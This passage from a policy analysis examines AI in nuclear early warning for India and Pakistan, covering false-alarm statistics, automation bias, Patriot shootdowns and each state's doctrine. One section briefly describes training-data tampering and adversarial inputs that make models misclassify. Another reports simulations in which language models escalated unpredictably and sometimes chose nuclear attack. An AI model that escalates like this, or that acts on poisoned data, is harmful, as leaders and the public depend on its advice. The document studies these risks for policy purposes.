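0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives *n* = 299. A state that observed ten suitable launches a year would need 30 years. Similarly, to show that false alarms occur on no more than one day in 1,000, the system would have to run for about 2,995 days, or more than eight years, without a single one. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever engineers retrain the model. They can run thousands of tests in simulation instead, but those tests show only how the model performs in the simulated world.

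States with few sensors are at a particular disadvantage because they have less data for training models. The United States retired the last two satellites of its 1970s infrared programme only this year (Albon 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). It should have decades of recordings, although models trained on them may need retraining for the new sensors. India, Pakistan and North Korea have far fewer recordings. Their best are likely to be of their own tests, but they need to recognise an opponent's missiles. An attack on a flattened path may be especially unfamiliar if the opponent has seldom or never tested a missile that way.

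A state could buy a model trained elsewhere, but the results of Pang and colleagues suggest that it might perform much worse with the buyer's sensors and terrain. Sharing data would help, and Hruby and Miller credit open communities with much of the progress in civilian machine learning, but states keep most missile-warning recordings secret. Horowitz uses a missile-launch detector trained on too little data as an example of how overconfidence in a new technology could do great harm.

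### Deception and tampered data

An opponent may also try to mislead the system. A jammer can copy a radar's signals and send back altered versions that look like real targets, causing false alarms or hiding real missiles, according to *Physics-Guided Variational Causal Intervention Network for Few-Shot Radar Jamming Recognition*. Models can look for inconsistencies across successive radar images, as in *Two-Stage Multi-Frame Fusion Model for Radar Anti-Jamming Target Detection with Range-Doppler Maps*. But a filter that removes suspicious signals too aggressively may also weaken the echo of a real missile.

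Hruby and Miller describe two further weaknesses of learned models. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can cause mistakes that may stay hidden until the model is in use. Even without that access, an attacker may still be able to design an input that looks normal to a person but that the finished model misclassifies. They also raise the possibility that a third party might fake signals of an incoming attack. They recommend rigorous testing before a model enters service and continuous checks afterwards, but they wrote in 2021 that methods for such testing were still at an early stage. A state that buys both its radar and its software from abroad may find the training data especially hard to inspect.

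### High accuracy and consistent accuracy

A model that usually gives the right answer may still be too inconsistent for a system that runs all day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this gap in 18 general-purpose AI models, using 544 questions that most people can answer easily, grouped into families of four closely related questions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on every question in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than with text.

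The results from Kelly and colleagues are more directly relevant to a general-purpose model, which a state might use to read images or summarise reports for its officers, than to a specialised missile detector. They did not test missile detectors, so their results cannot be used to estimate a detector's error rate. A specialised detector does a narrower job and need not give varying answers to the same input. However, it may also be inconsistent across similar inputs, handling one cloud correctly and a slightly different cloud wrongly.

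Even a small error rate per image can produce frequent false alarms when a system runs continuously. A system that examines one image every ten seconds examines 8,640 a day. To keep the chance of a false alarm to about 1 in 100 per day, it could wrongly report a launch in only about 1 image in 864,000, assuming errors are independent. Checking a hot spot over several images helps, but a cloud that resembles a launch in one image may do so in all of them.

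### What one alarm would mean

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. The base rate is the probability of an attack before taking any alarm into account. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem and is not an estimate for any country.

Suppose that on each day of a crisis there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack. The system detects 99% of attacks, and on a day without an attack it has a 1-in-100 chance of giving a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

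*P*(attack | alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. It is easier to follow with whole numbers. In 100,000 such days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. The other 99,900 days would bring 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms would be real, or about 9%.

If machine learning cut false alarms tenfold without missing any more attacks, there would be about 100 false alarms alongside the 99 real ones, so an alarm would have about a 50% chance of being real. That is a large improvement, but still a terrible basis for launching a nuclear weapon.

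A tenfold cut in false alarms may also be hard to achieve. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reports that in network security, a field with plenty of data, most machine-learning systems still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and only rare ones reached 1 in 1,000. Those rates are not per day, so they can't be applied directly to missile warning.

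The result depends heavily on the base rate of attack, which nobody knows. If the chance of attack were 1 in 100 per day, an alarm from the original system would have a 50% chance of being real. If it were 1 in a million, the alarm would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. Leaders who become convinced that war is coming will therefore have reason to take the same alarm much more seriously, and they will trust it too much if their fear is exaggerated.

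Searching more widely also produces more false alarms. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows mathematically that as the number of people or objects under surveillance grows while the number of real targets stays the same, false positives eventually outnumber true ones. If a model checked 10,000 sites a day for launch preparations and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, analysts would have ten false leads every day.

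### Two sensors and one shared model

Adding a second sensor can help more than improving the first. Suppose the second has the first's original quality, with 99% detection and a 1-in-100 chance of a false alarm, and its errors are independent. It would detect about 98 of the 99 attacks that the first detects, but repeat only about ten of the first's 999 false alarms. An alarm from both sensors would then have about a 91% chance of being real. However, requiring both sensors for a full alarm would raise the share of attacks that fail to trigger one from 1% to about 2%, and officers would have to wait for the slower sensor.

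Most of this gain comes from the sensors making independent errors. A sunlit cloud that triggers a false alarm from an infrared satellite should not create a radar echo. But if one model interprets the data from both sensors, a flaw in the model can affect both results. Engineers might have trained it on a simulation with the same mistake in the heat and radar data. Or the model might have learned to treat a faint radar echo as a missile whenever the satellite reports a launch. The radar would then appear to confirm a launch that its data alone would not support.

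The table shows how quickly the benefit disappears if some share of the false alarms has a common cause and appears on both sensors at once. Each sensor's false-alarm rate stays at 1 in 100.

| Share of each sensor's false alarms with a common cause | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 16% |
| All | 9% |

If only a tenth of false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors, adding the second sensor helps slightly less than cutting one sensor's false alarms tenfold. If all false alarms have such a cause, the second sensor adds nothing, but officers would still see two alarms and might feel much surer than they should.

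A state can reduce this danger by keeping the two assessments separate until the end, with different models, training data and engineers. It could also keep a hand-written program as one of the checks. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* notes that hand-designed methods are not much affected by unfamiliar scenes, although they produce many false alarms and misses. Their mistakes are therefore likely to differ from a learned model's, so they are useful as a second check even if they are less accurate overall.

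Two different programs reading the same radar cannot replace a second sensor, because a false echo would reach both programs. A state with only one radar covering an approach could benefit more from buying an ordinary second sensor than a more sophisticated model for its existing radar.

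## Would people still check the machine?

An officer is usually the last check on a false alarm before it reaches a leader. That check can fail because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, an officer might overlook a missile track on the radar because the software raised no alarm. It also leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when an officer passes on a satellite's false alarm although the radar shows nothing.

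### Experiments in the cockpit

The best-known evidence is an aviation experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how they tested 80 students in a basic flight simulator. Half the students had a computer that prompted them to respond to events, and half had only their instruments. Both groups knew that the instruments were completely reliable, and the experimenters warned the first group that the computer was not. When the computer failed to flag an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, while students without it missed the same events 3% of the time. When the computer gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

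*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over 100 events, the computer missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Nearly a quarter of the students who had the computer followed all six wrong instructions. Yet the students underrated the computer, guessing on average that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors, so many may have stopped looking at the gauges.

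Students who had the computer still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. They did better on ordinary events but worse on the few where the computer was wrong. Those few matter most in early warning, and a good average score could hide how badly people handle them.

Professional pilots did no better in a similar test. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, according to Aviation Today. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. The pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

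The imaginary warning system in the previous section produced 999 false alarms for every 99 real ones, so an alarm had a 9% chance of being real. The students followed wrong instructions 65% of the time. If officers passed on false alarms at the same rate, and passed on every real one, about 649 false alarms would get through, and the chance that an alarm was real would rise only to 13%. An independent second sensor raised it to 91%. The 13% is only an illustration, because officers facing a possible nuclear war would surely look harder than students earning course credit. But a person who doesn't look at other evidence improves the odds much less than a second sensor does.

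### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and other air defence systems, explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

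On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile that homes in on radars, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. FlightGlobal reports that the battery's crew was newly trained, was monitoring up to 50 tracks and had less than a minute to decide.

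Automation bias explains at most part of the Tornado shootdown. The device that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had failed, and US investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also listed Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles, its rules of engagement and the crew's training as contributory factors, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003*.

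After this accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could double-check before Patriot fired. Then radio interference created a false missile track, and the officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. It destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. The Army had added a human decision, but the officer who made it either did not know or did not remember what his order would do.

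Hawley was not surprised by the accidents. The automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, an earlier system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less to confuse it. He had argued for caution in 1992, but Patriot's use against Iraqi missiles the year before had made the Army overconfident. After the 2003 accidents, the general in charge of air defence asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Officers in a missile-warning centre have much the same job, but their quiet periods may last for years.

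### A little knowledge of AI

People who know a little about AI may be the most inclined to follow its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

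Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most.

Their explanation is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. People who know nothing about AI tend to be wary of it. With a little experience, they feel they understand it but have not yet learned where it fails. People who know more are better at judging when to rely on it and when to check it.

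The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. The percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so some of the people at the peak were right to follow the advice. The differences are also modest, and few respondents were real experts. Only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Another result may matter more to a state that buys its warning software abroad. Respondents were more likely to change their answer if they read that the AI or analyst had "undergone extensive testing and training", even though this description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A seller's brochure could have the same effect on officers who cannot test the product themselves.

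### Learning to trust the right amount

Horowitz describes three stages in how people come to trust a new technology. In the first, they expect more of it than it can do, so automation bias is most likely at this stage. Accidents and disappointments then lead to a "trust gap", in which they trust the technology too little even as it improves. He compares this to the reluctance of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. In the third stage, which he calls calibration, experience brings people's expectations into line with the technology's performance.

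In early warning, the first stage could lead an officer to believe a false alarm. In the second, the officer might ignore software that had correctly identified an alarm as false. Horowitz thinks a small trust gap could be useful in detecting missile attacks, as a hedge against automation bias. He calls his model notional and notes that some technologies improve steadily without the early hype.

The model is less reassuring for a state with few trained operators, because calibration depends on experience. American officers in 1980 held warning calls several times a day, which gave them plenty of practice at dismissing harmless events. If a smaller state's system produced one serious false alarm a year, an officer on a two-year posting would see two. What officers learned from these alarms would be lost if the few who had seen them moved on, and some of it would no longer apply once engineers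 retrained the warning system's software.

The state might also face its first nuclear crisis while its officers still trusted the system too much. The US Army could investigate its Patriot accidents and change its procedures, though Hawley doubts that it fully understands those accidents even now. A state that launched nuclear weapons on a false warning might not get the chance to do the same.

Officers could gain some experience by using similar software in conventional air defence, where alarms are more frequent. But when a missile is about to hit an air base, firing an interceptor at once is often right, and an officer who has done that successfully many times may be too quick to accept a nuclear warning.

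### What a person can do in under a minute

Raytheon has described its Patriot system as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. An override is of little use if the operator lacks the time or information to judge when to use it. The same is true of a government's pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

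A government could truthfully say that its warning system has a human in the loop even if that person has no way to find evidence that the software is wrong. For example, two officers might each have 45 seconds to review an alarm. The first can see the satellite image and the original radar data, talk to the radar crew, and reject the alarm. The second sees only the words "missile attack, 97% confidence" and a button to approve the alarm.

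The second officer is still of some use, because a person may have information about the political situation that the software lacks. Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly because an attack with five missiles made no sense to him. In a crisis, though, the same kind of reasoning could make a false alarm more believable.

Even the first officer would have little time to check an alert. If reading it took 10 seconds and reporting a conclusion took 15, 20 seconds would remain. That may be enough to look at a second sensor's data if they are already on the screen, but probably not to find them in another program or to call a radar site if nobody answers immediately. Software could help by showing the original data from both sensors side by side before displaying its own conclusion.

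Officers also need permission to act on what they find. In June 1980, American officers had sensor data that showed no attack, but following their checklists kept the alarm going. The system also needs a default for when a busy officer does nothing. A leader may receive an unchecked alarm if the system passes it on, but a real attack may go unreported if the system holds it back.

### Language models as advisers

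A language model could summarise the evidence for a leader or recommend a response. Chernavskikh and Palayer, writing for the Swedish research institute SIPRI in 2025, warn that opaque recommendations from decision-support software can bias a leader towards acting. The model can also give reasons for its recommendation, but these may not make the advice easier to check. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that AI errors are now often plausible but false statements instead of obvious failures.

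*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in simulated crises lasting 14 turns. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but could be more aggressive and differed significantly on individual actions.

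The rate of nuclear use in these games is weak evidence of the real risk, because behaviour in a game may not predict behaviour in a real crisis. The models in the first study were running countries, not advising leaders who could refuse. Different instructions might have produced different choices, and newer models have replaced all five. Human players also know that nobody will die. The models' unpredictability is more worrying, because an adviser whose recommendation changes with small details of the scenario is hard to test in advance and hard for a leader to question in a few minutes.

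### Can training fix it?

Horowitz argues that pessimists overestimate how careless militaries would be. Militaries want their systems to work, have strong reasons to train operators against automation bias, and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. Tired, angry or badly trained people also make fatal mistakes without such software, and they can reject a machine's correct output. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew overrode it and shot the aircraft down.

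Kahn and colleagues also provide the best evidence that military users can resist automation bias. They gave the same aircraft-recognition task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. Looking only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and AI background, they estimated that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

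The cadets had training in both AI and military decisions, but the study cannot show that this training caused the difference between them and the public. The cadets had also done much better in the practice rounds, and they took the survey three years later. The study did not test errors of omission. Both groups followed wrong advice far less often than Skitka's students did, perhaps partly because they had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. The tasks in the two studies differed in many other ways, but a warning centre could try having its operators answer first, if there were time.

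In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that three precautions made no measurable difference to either kind of error: adding another crew member, telling students that they must verify the computer's instructions, and displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction. Explaining automation bias to students reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but they missed just as many events that the computer failed to flag.

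Failure drills are more promising. Horowitz cites an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) in which people who had experienced rare computer failures during training checked the computer's advice more thoroughly afterwards. A state with few real false alarms could insert artificial ones into its exercises to teach officers what a convincing mistake looks like. The drills would have to continue as the software improved. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

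Training must also teach officers when to believe the machine. The West Point cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of trials. Some may just have been confident in their first answer. But an officer equally confident that an attack had begun might dismiss software that had correctly traced the alarm to sunlight on a cloud.

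## What have India and Pakistan adopted?

India and Pakistan have both brought AI into their armed forces, but there is no public confirmation that either uses it to warn of a nuclear attack. Some of their military uses of AI are documented, meaning an outside observer saw the system or an independent record of it exists. Others are officially asserted, meaning a government or senior officer announced them and outsiders cannot check. Analysts have inferred the rest from purchases, satellite images and each country's past practice.

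The effect AI could have also depends on who gives the orders, how quickly crews could fire the weapons, and what the sensors can detect.

### India's promise to strike second

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) reports that India published an outline of its nuclear command structure in January 2003 and has released little official detail since. Only the Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, may authorise nuclear use. An Executive Council under the national security adviser gives advice and carries out the orders, and a military Strategic Forces Command manages the weapons. The government also said it had approved alternative chains of command for retaliation.

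In the same statement, India commits to no first use, meaning that it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, and says that the retaliation would be massive. The one exception is that India reserves the right to answer a major biological or chemical attack with nuclear weapons.

A government that means this has little need to launch on warning. Because it plans to retaliate for an attack rather than pre-empt one, it could respond to an alarm by moving its leaders to safety and checking again. It could argue that a missile already in the air counts as first use by the other side, but the published doctrine doesn't require it to retaliate before the missile lands.

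Pakistani analysts are less willing to rely on the promise. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (ed. Topychkanov, SIPRI, 2020), Saima Aman Sial argues that Indian doctrine has shifted towards counterforce and pre-emption. Her evidence is mostly about equipment, such as accurate cruise missiles and missile defences. This equipment would help with a first strike, but India could also want it for other reasons.

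India's nuclear weapons may be getting quicker to use. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026. Analysts have long assumed that India stores its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. But it now keeps some missiles in sealed canisters and sends submarines on patrol, which suggests that it may be fitting some warheads in advance. Kristensen and Korda think India may have started to deploy a small number on one submarine that occasionally patrols. IMPRI's *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads* notes that the Indian government has not acknowledged the estimate, so the deployment remains an inference.

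There is stronger evidence for the submarine fleet itself. Indian media, citing defence sources, reported that the navy commissioned its third nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarine, INS *Aridhaman*, on 3 April 2026. The government made no announcement, but the defence minister praised the vessel by name on social media that day, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026).

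Submarines strengthen India's second-strike capability, which gives its leaders more reason to wait out a doubtful alarm. But a submarine on nuclear patrol has to carry complete weapons, so India loses the safeguard of storing warheads and missiles separately. An article in South Asian Voices (2026), an online magazine on the region's security, suggests that nuclear states under growing outside pressure may keep overall central control while allowing some local flexibility. It presents this as a theory and says that reports of the changes are still unconfirmed.

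### Pakistan's refusal to promise

Pakistan's prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, which includes civilian and military leaders. The Strategic Plans Division does the authority's daily work. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) quotes a former official of the division, who says it plans operations, manages storage and budgets, controls the movement of nuclear forces, and carries out the authority's decisions on nuclear use.

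Pakistan has long been deliberately vague about when it would use nuclear weapons. When President Asif Ali Zardari appeared to favour a no-first-use policy in 2008, the military objected. In May 2024 Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises the National Command Authority, said that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy".

The refusal is mainly about an Indian invasion. Pakistan's doctrine of "full spectrum deterrence" includes short-range, low-yield weapons meant to stop Indian troops from crossing the border in a quick conventional attack. Kidwai said in 2015 that Pakistan expected such an attack to involve eight or nine brigades (about 32,000 to 36,000 soldiers) within two to four days. India's alleged plan for this attack, known as "cold start", is not official.

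So the most important information in Pakistan's decision whether to use nuclear weapons first might come from drones, satellites and field reports showing how far Indian troops had advanced, rather than from missile radar. Pakistan's leaders would have hours or days to consider it. Software that exaggerated the advance could be as dangerous as software that mistook a cloud for a missile, but nobody would count it as nuclear AI because it would belong to the conventional army.

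If Pakistan stores its warheads as officials have described, it could not launch on warning in peacetime. Samar Mubarakmand, a former head of Pakistan's National Defence Complex, said in 2013 that the country kept each warhead in three or four parts at three or four locations and would assemble it only "at the eleventh hour". Sial writes that the commanders who hold the missiles do not hold the warheads. Nobody could collect a warhead's parts from several sites during a missile flight of five to eight minutes.

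However, these descriptions are old and apply to peacetime. If Pakistan assembled its weapons early in a crisis, it would lose the protection of separate storage just as false alarms became most dangerous. Kidwai's more recent phrase, an "operationally ready nuclear capability", could describe either assembled weapons or separate storage. Pakistan is also developing a nuclear cruise missile for submarines, and Sial expects that deploying it would make separate storage impossible at sea.

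Even simple facts about Pakistani nuclear decisions can be hard to establish. On 10 May 2025, during the fighting with India, news agencies reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the country's highest nuclear body. The defence minister first played the meeting down and then said it had never happened. *Stability under Pressure* (Akhtar 2026), a Pakistani analysis of the crisis, treats the absence of a meeting as deliberate restraint. Outsiders who cannot agree on whether the authority met are unlikely to know what software its staff use.

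### Radars, aircraft and satellites

India's best-known missile-warning sensor is still the Green Pine radar, which it bought from Israel by 2002. It has since ordered five regiments of the Russian S-400 air defence system for about $5 billion. The S-400 has its own radars, but it mainly protects particular areas by shooting down aircraft and missiles. India also flies Israeli Phalcon radars on Russian-built Il-76 aircraft to detect lower-flying targets.

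India has also been developing two interceptors of its own, one for high altitudes and one for low. In August 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a broader plan, Mission Sudarshan Chakra, for a nationwide defensive shield by 2035. A shield of that size would need many more sensors than India is known to have.

Satellites are the largest gap. In 2020 India had no satellites officially in service for nuclear early warning, according to Boulanin and colleagues. India shot down one of its own satellites in March 2019, which took impressive tracking. But the test is poor evidence that India can detect an attack, because the crew knew the satellite's orbit in advance and a warning system has to find a missile without prior notice.

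Less is publicly known about Pakistan's sensors. Its air force flies Swedish Erieye radars on Saab 2000 aircraft, which can look for low-flying aircraft and cruise missiles. The defence ministry's product catalogue advertises an electronic intelligence system that automatically identifies radars by their signals. Such a system could detect an Indian aircraft that had switched on its radar, but not a ballistic missile that emits no signal.

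Boulanin and colleagues list no Pakistani radar built to detect ballistic missiles. This is weak evidence that none exists, because their list covers automation and might leave out an ordinary radar.

Pakistan depends heavily on equipment from China, which supplied 55% of its arms imports between 2008 and 2018. In June 2025 Pakistan's government said that China had offered it KJ-500 radar aircraft and the HQ-19 missile-defence system. If delivered, they would give Pakistan another way to detect low-flying weapons and some ability to track ballistic missiles.

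### Where one failure would hurt most

India's weakest point is probably that it relies on a few long-range radars and has no warning satellite. If the radar covering the route to New Delhi failed, air defence radars near the city might still detect a missile, but later. A timely warning of the fastest flight from Sargodha leaves 190 seconds, and a one-minute delay would use up almost a third of that.

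Cutting India's leaders off from their nuclear forces seems harder than disabling the country's early warning sensors. India says it has alternative chains of command, and it can move leaders and headquarters much farther from the border than Pakistan can. Its submarines are the exception, because a submarine that has lost contact with its commanders cannot receive an order to fire or to stop. It could then act only if its officers had some authority of their own.

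In Pakistan, the critical point is more likely to be the National Command Centre. Sial's chapter in Topychkanov cites official statements that this centre monitors and controls all deployments of strategic weapons. If it lost power or communications, leaders might lose track of both their own forces and India's. Separate storage adds to the problem because staff at several sites would need clear instructions before they could assemble and move weapons. The Strategic Plans Division's headquarters is also near the Nur Khan air base, which India struck in 2025.

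All of this is inference. Both countries may have spare command posts and buried cables that they have never disclosed and would have good reason to keep secret.

### What SIPRI found in 2020

In 1988, long before India had openly tested a nuclear weapon, one of its ministers warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that new sensors and computers put nuclear command and control systems "in danger of becoming increasingly automated".

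Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI looked for signs of AI in the nuclear forces of every nuclear-armed state except Israel. They found that India had an integrated early warning system in research and development, but could not tell whether it used AI. They concluded that AI did not yet play a crucial role in Indian nuclear weapons, but that its role would probably grow.

India's main military laboratory for AI and robotics dated from 1986 and employed more than 300 people. But by one estimate, only 4% of the country's AI professionals had worked on newer methods such as deep neural networks. A defence ministry task force whose remit included nuclear warfare had delivered a report on military AI in 2018, but the ministry had not published it in full.

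Pakistan's military announced in 2012 that its "fully automated" Strategic Command and Control Support System gave decision-makers at the National Command Centre a continuous picture of all strategic assets. The announcement describes a system for informing people, though "fully automated" could suggest a machine able to run a nuclear war. The SIPRI researchers could not establish what the automation did.

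The Pakistani system was already in service in 2012, and Boulanin and colleagues place the current revival of AI in the 2010s, so the system more likely collected and displayed data automatically than learned from it. They count it among Pakistani systems that use AI, but their category is broad enough to include cruise missiles that navigate by comparing the ground below with a stored map, which requires no machine learning.

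They judged Pakistan the least able of the nuclear-armed states to use recent AI for nuclear purposes. Pakistan trained too few engineers, lost many of the best to foreign employers, and relied on other countries for computing equipment and software. It spent about $3.3 million on AI in 2018. India budgeted $480 million for the following financial year, but that sum covered emerging technologies in general, and much of it was civilian.

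The ranking is less certain than it sounds, partly because it puts Pakistan below North Korea, about which the researchers could say very little. They also expected Pakistan to get AI mainly from abroad. If so, a shortage of engineers at home would hinder testing and maintaining a system more than buying one.

### What has changed since

India created two defence AI bodies in 2019, according to *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (Khan, 2026), a commentary by a former deputy director of the Stimson Center's South Asia programme. The Defence AI Council, under the defence minister, sets direction, and the Defence AI Project Agency promotes adoption. Khan also reports that India's conventional forces now include automated air defence networks and AI-assisted surveillance.

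India's published spending on military AI is modest. An undated article in South Asian Voices, with figures up to about 2023, puts the project agency's budget at $12 million a year. The S-400 purchase cost more than 400 times that amount. The comparison probably understates military AI spending, since the three services and the state laboratories have their own budgets, but it suggests that India was still spending far more on radars and interceptors than on the software that might interpret their data.

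*AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan*, a Pakistani study (Mirza and Mujahid, 2025), cites a much larger figure, an Indian investment of $1.25 billion in AI announced in 2024, in arguing that India leads a regional arms race. That investment is for a national programme, and treating it as a military budget would badly exaggerate the race.

India's official publications still contain almost nothing about nuclear uses of AI. Saalman notes that a 2022 defence ministry report on military AI, which covers topics from logistics to autonomous weapons, does not contain the word "nuclear". Indian diplomats she interviewed in 2018 refused to discuss the subject. She found that Indian discussion of AI in missile defence was limited to a few academic papers.

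The clearest link Saalman found between AI and India's nuclear forces is in manufacturing. In February 2025, the director of a state missile laboratory said it was using AI to streamline production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. An algorithm that detects a flaw in a rocket casing may make the missile more reliable, but it doesn't affect whether an officer trusts a radar warning.

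Pakistan's air force opened a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020, and the army set up a centre for emerging technologies within its cyber command in 2022. In February 2026 the air force completed an exercise called Golden Eagle, which Khan describes as focused on AI-enabled operations, with crewed aircraft working alongside strike drones. These are signs of interest and organisation, but weak evidence of whether Pakistan has overcome the shortages SIPRI identified in 2020.

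The best-documented use of AI in Pakistan's nuclear establishment is access control. Sial, who visited the Strategic Plans Division several times, saw software controlling entry to the site. She writes that Pakistan's strategic organisations check fingerprints, retinas and faces to control access.

| Country | Reported use of AI or automation | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Integrated early warning system | AI unconfirmed | Boulanin and colleagues could not tell whether it used AI |
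| India | Production of nuclear-capable missiles | Officially asserted | Director of a state laboratory, 2025 |
| India | Faster image processing on Rafale aircraft | Inferred | Trade reports on the French equipment |
| India | Control and monitoring software on nuclear vessels | Inferred | Analysts' accounts of naval plans |
| India | 140 surveillance systems on its borders | Documented in outline | Press and academic accounts, which differ on where they are |
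| Pakistan | Access control at nuclear organisations | Documented | Sial's visits |
| Pakistan | "Fully automated" command support system | Officially asserted; role of AI unclear | Military announcements, 2012 |
| Pakistan | Automatic identification of radar signals | Officially asserted | Defence ministry catalogue |
| Pakistan | AI-enabled air force exercise | Officially asserted | Golden Eagle, 2026 |

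Kristensen and Korda describe a similar pattern worldwide. They consider it clear that machine learning now contributes to many nuclear command and control systems, and say it is generally assumed to do so mainly in support roles such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring. This assumption is reasonable for India and Pakistan, but it is hard to verify because a state that used AI to advise its leaders in a crisis would be unlikely to disclose it.

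### AI in the fighting of May 2025

AI was used to mislead people during the four-day conflict. Akhtar writes that fabricated content and AI-aided disinformation made events harder to verify and increased the risk of misperception. It is harder to establish how much of the false material came from AI and how much was old footage with a new caption.

Rumours about nuclear sites were especially dangerous. Videos by local people appeared to show an explosion at the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha, an area long associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme. An Indian air marshal denied that India had targeted the site. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that any explosion there may have been unintentional. If a convincing fake had shown a burning warhead store, Pakistani leaders could have asked the staff on site, but Indian leaders would have had to guess how Pakistan would react.

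False videos also affect missile warning indirectly, because an officer who considers the political situation when judging an alarm, as Petrov did, may be relying on news of attacks that never happened.

According to South Asian Voices, China reportedly gave Pakistan on-site technical support during the conflict and shared live data on Indian forces. If the reports are right, Pakistan had more information than its own sensors provided. Sharing live data doesn't prove that AI was used, and there is no public account of what software processed the data. Information about Indian aircraft or ships would also differ from a warning of missile launches.

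Data from China could give Pakistan a useful second check, but China could delay it, filter it or cut it off, and Pakistani officers might be unable to tell whether a gap in the data meant that nothing was happening. India has a milder form of the same problem because it may need foreign spare parts and software updates for its Israeli and Russian equipment.

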